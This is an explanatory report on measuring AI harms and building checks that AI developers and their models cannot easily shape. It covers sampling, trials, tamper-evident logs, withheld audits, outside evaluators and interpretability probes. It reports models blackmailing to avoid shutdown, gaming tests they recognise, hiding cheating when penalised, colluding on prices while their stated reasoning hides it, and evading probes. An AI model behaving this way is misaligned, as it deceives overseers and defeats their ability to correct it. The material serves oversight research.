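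Rare harms require very large samples. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations and reviewers recognise half of the harmful ones they read. They will then recognise one in every 20,000 on average. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they have to read about three times that number, or 60,000:

*conversations to read ≈ 3 ÷ (rate of harm × share recognised)*

| Share of harmful cases that reviewers recognise | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Highest rate of harm that fits a clean sample of 60,000 |
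|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 60,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | About 600,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| None | No number is enough | No limit |

The last column matters most to a company whose reviewers have found no harm in their sample, because that result is reassuring only if they would have recognised any harm that was there.

Pinterest gets more out of each sample by concentrating on risky content. Software scores every item for risk. Items with high scores are more likely to be sampled, and the estimate gives them less weight to compensate. In the chatbot example, suppose the riskiest 1% of conversations contain half of the harmful ones. One in 200 conversations in that riskiest group is harmful, so reviewers need to read only about 1,200 of them for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. Conversations with low scores must still have some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out any harm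 that the software overlooks.

The share of cases that reviewers recognise is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the ones they missed. One way to estimate it is to have two people review the same cases separately. Zhang, Wang and Lei did this in *Catching One in Five* (2026) with 80 test conversations from a coffee brand's AI ordering agent. One reviewer flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. The second reviewer therefore caught about half of what the first found, and the first caught 8 of the second's 9. If their misses were unrelated, the two together missed only about one more. But both reviewers would miss a defect that looks normal to everybody, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

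False alarms cause the opposite error. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of everything it flags is innocent. With a rarer harm the problem is much worse. Among 60,000 conversations with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who recognises half of the harm and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations will flag 3 real cases and 60 false ones. A standard formula corrects for this:

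*true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share recognised − false-alarm rate)*

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.105%, and the formula gives back the true rate of 0.01%. But small mistakes in the inputs can change the result a lot. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.11% and the company believes it is 0.10%, the formula gives 0.03%, three times the true rate. With only about 60 flagged conversations, having experts reread each one would be safer.

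The formula is useless when a check never flags anything. In 100 test conversations with the coffee agent, the automated check reported no failures, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the company had not connected these notes to the pass-or-fail result. Zhang and colleagues studied a single product, so their numbers may not apply to others, but for any product, a report of zero failures is uninformative if the check hasn't been tested.

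Some harm is not visible in a single conversation. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to one transcript at a time, so they could not follow a harm that built up over months. The harm done by the imaginary savings assistant, which steered people towards more expensive funds, is hard to see for a different reason: each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. Suppose the assistant chooses between two equally good funds and recommends the more expensive one 60% of the time. In 400 conversations, it would recommend that fund about 240 times, while a neutral adviser would do so about 200 times. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A reviewer could find the pattern without recognising any single recommendation as bad, but only if they thought to compare the fees.

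### Comparing people with and without the system

A randomised trial applies the same idea to people. Researchers randomly assign people to use an AI system or not, then measure the same outcome in everyone. The groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be luck probably comes from the system. No one has to trace any particular person's problem to the AI.

Suppose 2.0% of people normally have an episode of severe depression in a given year, and a chatbot raises this to 2.2%. A trial would need about 81,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance. About 1,620 people would have an episode in the group without the chatbot and 1,782 in the group with it. The chatbot caused the extra 162 cases, but nobody could tell which of the 1,782 they were. If the rise were only to 2.1%, each group would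 need about 315,000 people.

Trials of chatbots are far smaller than this. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a fairly small shift in an average score. In the depression example, each group of that size would have about eight cases, with or without the chatbot. We can therefore learn about common, mild effects such as loneliness from existing trials, but hardly anything about rare disasters.

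### What the trials have found

The most direct test so far took AI away from people who already used it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) and reported seeing more people in person. Their general wellbeing and emotional state did not measurably change.

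An effect of this size can't be seen in any one person. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if giving up AI made no difference. In 42% of their answers about how their social lives had changed, participants in the two-week group reported little or no change.

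The result is tentative. Zhao and colleagues had designed the trial to detect an effect three times as large. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so they may have been less attached to it than other users. Only 74% of the one-day group finished, compared with 86% of the two-week group, which would bias the comparison if the people who dropped out were unusually lonely or unusually content. But a reanalysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial.

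Another trial found no such effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that asked 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But a simple comparison of two groups that small would fail about nine times in ten to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, the size Zhao and colleagues found. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect but not against one of that size.

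Other trials compared one kind of AI with another. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal dilemmas with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried three versions, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that followed its users' choices would have kept the version that did worse in the trial.

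Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for dependence on AI. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it act more or less like a friend, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, but did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

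Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern, which would be more than 43,000 additional people in a million users. But since about 23% of all participants showed the pattern, nobody could tell which individuals the friendlier AI had affected. The pattern is milder than clinical addiction, and the statistical evidence for a difference between the versions was not strong.

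The trial also shows why a short test can mislead. In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who compared the versions in single conversations would have overestimated how much people liked the friendlier ones.

Trials can also measure changes in belief that the person might never notice. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured people's political opinions before and after a conversation with an AI trying to persuade them, and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the AI's effect remained. The effect faded more in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where it fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 at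 a later follow-up. A changed opinion isn't a harm in itself, so someone still has to judge whether the new belief is false or the method of persuasion was unfair.

Some trials have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that people who used a wellbeing chatbot reported more resilience than people on a waiting list, but it found no significant effect on negative feelings. The people on the waiting list were given nothing to do, so some of the improvement may have come from having any activity at all.

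### What a trial can't settle

A randomised trial can establish cause and effect only for what the researchers randomised. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use text or voice and to discuss different topics with ChatGPT, but let them decide how long to talk. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. This could mean that long conversations make people lonely or that people who are becoming lonely talk for longer. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial also can't show what would have happened without it.

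Averages can hide severe harm to a small group. If a chatbot worsens depression by half a standard deviation in 2% of users and does nothing to the rest, the average change is 0.01 standard deviations, and a simple trial would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it. If researchers could identify the vulnerable 2% in advance and study only them, they would need about 63 people per group. In the experiment by Williams and Carroll, the models learned to identify vulnerable users from what those users wrote, so overseers might be able to do the same.

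A trial also takes time, and it becomes harder to run once nearly everyone uses AI. If a chatbot changes how people behave across a school or workplace, it will also affect those who don't use it, so comparing them with users will understate the harm.

### Asking people who were exposed

A survey is usually quicker than a trial and can measure harm that has already happened. It also doesn't depend on people coming forward, as the survey of Mexican prisoners showed. If 3% of 1,000 randomly chosen users report that a chatbot's advice cost them money, the figure for all users is probably between 2% and 4%, even if none of them complained to the company.

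The wording of survey questions matters when people can't recognise the harm. Almost all of the savings assistant's 400,000 users would answer no if asked whether it had treated them unfairly, but asking which fund they had bought and what fee they were paying would reveal an excess of expensive funds. To detect false beliefs, a survey would have to test what people believe instead of asking whether anyone had misled them.

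People who don't answer a survey can also distort its results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, or 37%. Suppose 10% of those who replied had a serious problem. The rate in the original group would be about 4% if none of the others did, and about 23% if 30% of them did. The paper uses a statistical correction for this, but any such correction relies on assumptions about people who have stopped answering.

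They found that sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because heavy users had less contact with other people. This result fits what Zhao and colleagues found when they took AI away. This result alone would be weaker evidence, because people whose friendships were already failing may have turned to AI characters for company.

### Separating harm from exposure

When there is no trial or survey, analysts can only combine whatever figures exist. A rise in harm could then mean that a system has become more dangerous or that more people use it. To tell which, analysts have to estimate exposure, which is the number of people who could have been harmed, or the number of uses or decisions that could have caused the harm.

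Mengesha and colleagues start by writing a monitoring question with four parts: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For their count of self-harm conversations, the parts were:

- **Subject:** conversations between American users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them
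- **Timeframe:** a calendar year

The first two parts define exposure and the third defines harm. Changing any part changes the answer. For instance, the trend might be quite different if the subject were teenagers instead of all users.

The analyst then uses the best evidence available for each number, preferring a direct measurement, then a combination of partial sources, then a range from experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, such as 1,000 to 200,000 people affected, Mengesha and colleagues tell the analyst to give no estimate. This rule prevents people from mistaking missing data for evidence of safety. The team's attempt to track deepfake scams ended without a classification.

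An analyst who has estimates for two periods can compare them. Mengesha and colleagues call a harm "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls. If exposure falls, they call the harm "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when harm per exposure also falls.

They classified the self-harm conversations as mitigating because harm had grown less than exposure. After they allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the probability of that classification was only 59%, with a 10% probability that the harm was escalating and a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive.

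Even this may be too confident, because the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation rests largely on OpenAI's published tests of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other company as well. They calculated harm and exposure from the same estimate of how many people used chatbots and the same OpenAI figure for how many of them discussed suicide, so most errors in those figures cancelled out when they divided one by the other. The result then depended mainly on the share of bad responses, which they derived from OpenAI's tests and put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

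### High prices without an agreement

These methods could work for pricing software, but the law looks for a different kind of evidence. Competition law forbids companies to agree on high prices. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a court needs evidence of an agreement, so high prices that emerge without communication are generally lawful. The American cases about pricing software have followed this rule. In one, people who sold posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. A court would have no such evidence if an algorithm raised prices without an agreement.

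Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can happen, at least in a simulation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the type of algorithm they used, Q-learning, which learns by trial and error. In each round, every simulated company's algorithm sets a price, then receives its rivals' prices and its own profit. Over time, it increasingly chooses the prices that have earned the most in similar situations. The algorithms could not message each other and had no instructions to cooperate, but they still learned to charge more than competing companies would. When one cut its price, the others responded with lower prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high ones.

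This threat of retaliation can make high prices stable. Suppose a company earns €6,000 more today by undercutting its rival, but loses €5,000 on each of the next two days while the rival retaliates. A company that cares about the future almost as much as the present will keep its price high. One that values each day half as much as the day before will value the later losses at only €3,750 and cut its price.

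### Would it happen in a real market?

The main criticism is that the simulated markets were too simple. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical algorithms. If one company is less patient than another, it has more to gain from undercutting, as in the example, and high prices become harder to sustain. Real sellers also don't know exactly how demand will respond to a price. And Q-learning can take hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would be centuries at one price change a day.

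These objections are good reasons not to assume that real markets behave like the simulation, but they don't rule it out. Competing sellers may buy the same software, which would make their algorithms much more alike than their businesses. Software can also change prices many times a day. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automated pricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there is already between programs.

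Language models weaken the objection about speed, because their training gives them a great deal of information about business before they set their first price. Fish and colleagues (2026) found that pricing agents built on these models could reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. *Institutional AI* describes other simulations in which companies run by language models divided up the market without communicating directly, each specialising in different goods.

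Reading the agents' reasoning does not reliably reveal what they are doing. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model wrote openly that it intended to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not match how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour also kept prices above the competitive level. A regulator who looked only for suspicious reasoning could miss the second model and would learn little about how much customers overpaid in either case.

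### Comparing prices with a benchmark

Customers' losses can be measured without proof of an agreement, by comparing public prices with an estimate of what customers would have paid under competition. Suppose that two petrol stations would charge €1.60 a litre if they competed and €1.80 if they had the same owner. If their algorithms settle on €1.75, they have raised the price by 75% of that difference. A driver who buys 40 litres then pays €6 more than under competition, though nothing on the receipt shows it.

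Researchers know the competitive price in a simulation because they wrote the rules of the market, but in a real town they have to estimate it from costs and demand. A small error in that estimate can greatly change the calculated overcharge. The driver overpaid by only €2 if the true competitive price was €1.70, and by nothing if it was €1.75.

Comparing markets avoids part of this problem. *Learning to Charge More* cites a study in which pricing software raised profit margins only in markets with more than one station. A station without local rivals has nobody to coordinate with, so any effect of the software there would have another cause, such as more accurate predictions of demand. If the software had only improved predictions, margins should have risen at isolated stations too. This is some of the best evidence that the effect exists outside simulations, but it is weaker than evidence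 from a randomised trial because the stations chose whether to adopt the software.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collusion. One view is that algorithms collude only if they use a scheme such as punishing rivals for low prices. *Learning to Charge More* argues that algorithms can become stuck at high prices without any such scheme, so a test for punishment would miss them even though customers pay just as much. The paper also describes a proposed audit in which a regulator would use the data a pricing algorithm collects to check whether its behaviour could plausibly be innocent.

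Recent laws address only part of the problem. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids businesses to use them as part of a conspiracy or to coerce others into adopting their prices, and it makes lawsuits over these practices easier to start. In late 2025, New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. Both laws are aimed mainly at shared software, and neither clearly covers two companies that each train their own algorithm and never exchange anything, the situation Calvano and colleagues simulated. A law that covered it would need a trigger based on prices, which would give companies a strong reason to dispute the benchmark. In the petrol example, they would only have to persuade a court that the competitive price was €1.75.

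## Which records and checks can the monitored party not shape?

The monitored party can influence every record and check to some degree, but some are much harder to shape. A company can't quietly rewrite a record when an outsider holds proof of what it contained, and if a test looks like ordinary work, the model can't behave differently for it. But a good test can lose its value if the company then trains the model on the results.

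### Three questions for any check

- **Can the monitored party recognise the check?** An interrogator who knows when the doctor visits can plan around the visits.
- **Can it alter the record?** A company that holds the only copy of a log can edit or delete it.
- **Does the result feed back into its training or incentives?** A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the harm.

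Some checks work even when the monitored party can recognise them. If a lawyer attends every interrogation, the interrogator knows the lawyer is there but has no unwatched interrogation in which to use force. Recognition matters most when a check covers only part of what the monitored party does.

The table applies the questions to the main designs. Any check with consequences affects a company's incentives, usually by design. The danger is that the company finds it easier to change the evidence than its conduct.

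| Check | Can the monitored party recognise it? | Can it alter the record? | Does the result feed back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log that the company keeps | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company trains on it |
| Log with proof held outside | Yes | Not without exposure, once the proof has left the company | Yes, if the company trains on it |
| Standard test | Often | Not if outsiders run it | Yes, developers aim to pass |
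| Measurement in ordinary use | Rarely | Not if outsiders measure | Only after the results come out |
| Withheld audit | Sometimes | Not if outsiders hold it | No, unless the company selects models by their results |
| Outside evaluator with internal access | Yes | It may refuse data or redact the report | Yes, through reputation and regulation |
| Auditor the company hires | Yes | Depends on the contract | Yes, and the auditor may want to keep the client |
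| Employee report | Usually not in advance | It can limit what employees see | Yes, through penalties |
| Inspection of a model's internals | Probably not | Training can change the internals | Yes, if the company trains against it |

### Records made at the time of the act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act mostly lets the provider choose which events to log. But systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

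Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. The EU has postponed these duties, along with other high-risk rules, to at least December 2027.

The duty to log applies even before anyone notices harm. For the biased lender, a log of each applicant's postcode and result could reveal the pattern even though no single refusal looked wrong. But the six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. The record of Anthropic's January break-in was in the company's files for about seven months before anyone found it. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have deleted such a record before anyone found it.

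A log is also more useful if the model did not write it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an AI agent uses. An agent's written reasoning can explain why it deleted a file, but this is the agent's own account. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the cheating. The storage system's record of the deletion doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

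### How a chain of hashes exposes later edits

Article 12 does not say how to protect a log from editing. One method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a small change to the text gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. To chain the log entries, the software calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code.

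Here is a chain with three entries. The codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Previous code | Code | Code after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens customer file | 0000 | A41F | A41F |
| 2. Agent deletes customer file | A41F | 7C2E | 13B8 |
| 3. Agent reports task complete | 7C2E | D905 | 5E60 |

1. The software combines entry 1 with the starting code 0000 and gets A41F.
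2. It combines entry 2 with A41F and gets 7C2E.
3. It combines entry 3 with 7C2E and gets D905, which the company sends to a regulator.
4. A week later, someone at the company changes "deletes" to "reads" in entry 2. The code for that entry becomes 13B8, so the code for entry 3 becomes 5E60.
5. During an investigation, the regulator recalculates the codes from the log, gets 5E60 instead of D905, and knows that someone has changed something.

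The regulator needs its own copy of D905. Without it, the company could recalculate every code after the edit and produce a chain with no visible fault. The company can still rewrite entries until it sends the code, so a company that sends one every hour has up to an hour to change an entry. The code reveals practically nothing about customers, so the regulator doesn't have to see the log until it has a reason to investigate.

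A chain cannot show events that were never logged. If the agent had deleted the file while logging was off, all the codes would still match. The software could add an entry every minute even when nothing happened, so a missing entry would show that logging had stopped, but not what the agent did in the meantime. Finding that out would take a second record from someone else, such as the company that stores the files.

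### How a road test caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds that manufacturers know in advance. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015, the software identified a test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emission controls properly during the test but made them less effective on the road.

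In 2013, West Virginia University engineers measured emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary driving for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They attached portable instruments to the exhausts and drove the cars in California. The American limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had stayed within the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was mostly at or below the limit on the road too.

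Road tests are less precise than laboratory tests because traffic, weather and hills affect emissions. Even the BMW exceeded the limit on some hilly routes. But hills could not explain why a car emitted at least 15 times the limit, especially when another diesel stayed near the limit under similar conditions.

The measurements did not prove cheating, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In December 2014 it began updating the software in nearly 500,000 cars. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. They and the Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the high emissions, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. It later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

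Overseers of AI can make the same kind of comparison by giving a model similar work with and without signs of a test. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less when its prompt announced a benchmark. Testing can expose a problem even if the model recognises most of the tests. A model might take a harmful shortcut on 30% of its jobs but behave well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, 1,000 of them will still reveal about 60 shortcuts, which is far below the true rate but enough to show the problem. If it recognises every test, as Volkswagen's software practically did, running more of them won't reveal the shortcuts.

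### Tests that nobody trains on

A withheld audit is a test whose content and results nobody uses to train or tune the system. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows why such an audit is useful. AI models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each version misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

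| Training material | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | About 3% |
| A larger set of the better examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last two versions did equally well on the dilemmas. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that the researchers had kept out of the training. The version trained to give advice did better in those audits, using about one twenty-eighth as much training text.

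A released model followed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training, so the test was no longer a good warning of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say such training is risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much safer. They don't report that the misbehaviour moved elsewhere, so this is not evidence of displacement.

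A company can also spoil a withheld audit without training on it. Suppose it makes 20 versions of a model, each of which fails 10% of the time, and gives each the same 100 audit questions. By luck, the best-scoring version will fail only about 5. If the company releases that version and reports its score, the model will look twice as safe as it is. A fresh set of questions would correct the error, but only if the company doesn't use it to choose again.

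This limits what a developer can do with a bad result. If the developer keeps adjusting the model until the audit looks good, the audit is no longer withheld. It is safer to look for the general cause, try to fix it and then run a new audit. An outside body could hold the questions and give the developer only a summary, though this may not be enough to find the cause.

Outsiders usually can't tell how a company has used its tests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training merely taught the models to game them.

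### What METR learned inside Anthropic

The best recent example of outside access concerns the speed of AI research. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is triggered if AI has made progress about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it had not reached this level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the speed-up from AI was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

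The public sentence therefore matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close and uncertain that guess was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR then made its own estimate. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

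Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR's findings influenced that decision.

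Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a serious reason, since publishing the details could speed up the development that worries METR. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

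METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Marking the gaps is better than publishing a report that looks complete, because readers then know that evidence is missing. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion about this, so the cancelled check is not evidence of a bad result.

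Anthropic still had considerable control. It knew what METR was studying, could decline requests for data and could decide what the public saw. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Even so, the terms were better than in some of METR's other work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, but a company's power to block a review can make reviewers cautious even if the company never uses it.

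Evaluators don't always defer to the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey.

### Auditors that companies hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", in the White House's words (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

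An auditor who wants the client to renew the contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. The new auditors will be easier to trust if they can choose their own questions and publish what they find, including any refusal to give them data.

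Auditors may also lack a clear standard to audit against. Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could simply verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure, but that does not show that the procedure is adequate.

### Employees who report

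Employees can see things that never appear in the documents an auditor receives. In Chicago, the pattern of torture came to light after someone, apparently inside Burge's station, sent anonymous letters. But companies have tried to keep employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away former employees' equity if they criticised the company.

California's SB 53 protects some of these people. It forbids frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other laws might help an employee who discovered that the savings assistant was steering its users, but these rules would not, because the users' losses are not a catastrophe.

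The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. If an employee reports a breach and then loses their job, the employer has to prove that it had another good reason for the dismissal. The burden of proof shifts much as it does under the *Tomasi* rule, but a report followed by a dismissal triggers the shift, so the employee doesn't need to show that the AI system injured anyone.

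Legal protection for employees who report a problem works best when many of them know about it. If 100 employees know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only five know, it is about 10%, and better protection that raised each person's chance to 5% would increase it to only about 23%. A company can therefore weaken this check by restricting what each employee can see. Employees also can't report a model's misbehavior if none of them has noticed it.

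### Looking inside a model

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing provably cannot detect some hidden behaviour. That is one reason to examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany deception. A probe doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. Such reliance was the weakness of the Anthropic monitor that treated Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation as true.

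Apollo Research tested such probes in 2025 on a language model from Meta. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in its tests, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, a probe at that setting would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Apollo judged the method too weak to be a robust defence.

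Inspection can also help show whether a model recognises a test. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to that recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. This suggests some of its good behaviour depended on believing it was being tested. But changing a model's internals can disturb its behaviour in other ways, so the result is an imperfect measure of how it would behave in ordinary use.

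In another experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, and knew there was something to find, so their success can't be credited only to inspecting the model's internals.

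Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could craft inputs that made a model produce harmful answers while a probe classified its internal activity as harmless. In some tests, the share of harmful answers the probe caught fell from 100% to zero. Training could have a similar effect. If a company penalised a model whenever a probe flagged it for deception, the model might stop deceiving, or it might only stop producing the pattern the probe detects.

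In 2026, inspection is therefore most useful for giving investigators leads to follow up in transcripts and training records. A clean result means little unless the probe has already caught the same kind of behaviour in a model like the one being examined.

### Privacy, false alarms and expense

Detailed logs put users at risk. Conversations with a chatbot may include a diagnosis, a confession or a company's secrets, and anyone who steals the log gets all of it. Replacing names with codes only partly protects users, because other details can still identify them, as Sidhu and colleagues also point out. A hash chain can at least allow deletion, if the software first turns each entry into a string called a hash and then chains the hashes. The company can then delete a user's text, and the rest of the chain can still be verified. It could abuse this to remove embarrassing entries, but an investigator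 would see that text was missing and could ask why.

False alarms take up staff time. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that catches eight of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions will raise about 1,000 alerts. At five minutes each, that is 84 hours of work a day, enough for ten or eleven full-time reviewers. A less sensitive monitor that flags 0.01% of harmless actions would need about one reviewer, but it might catch only four of the ten harmful actions.

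Even with more automation, companies still need people to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors the rest. A company that relied only on automated monitors could have missed more than a third of the incidents.

Outside assessments need people with rare skills. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and about 27 person-weeks of work, to answer essentially one question. Doing the same at all six companies that promised to hire auditors would take one person more than three years. The companies also compete for these people. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer, which they turned down. METR had a colleague without this conflict of interest review their work.
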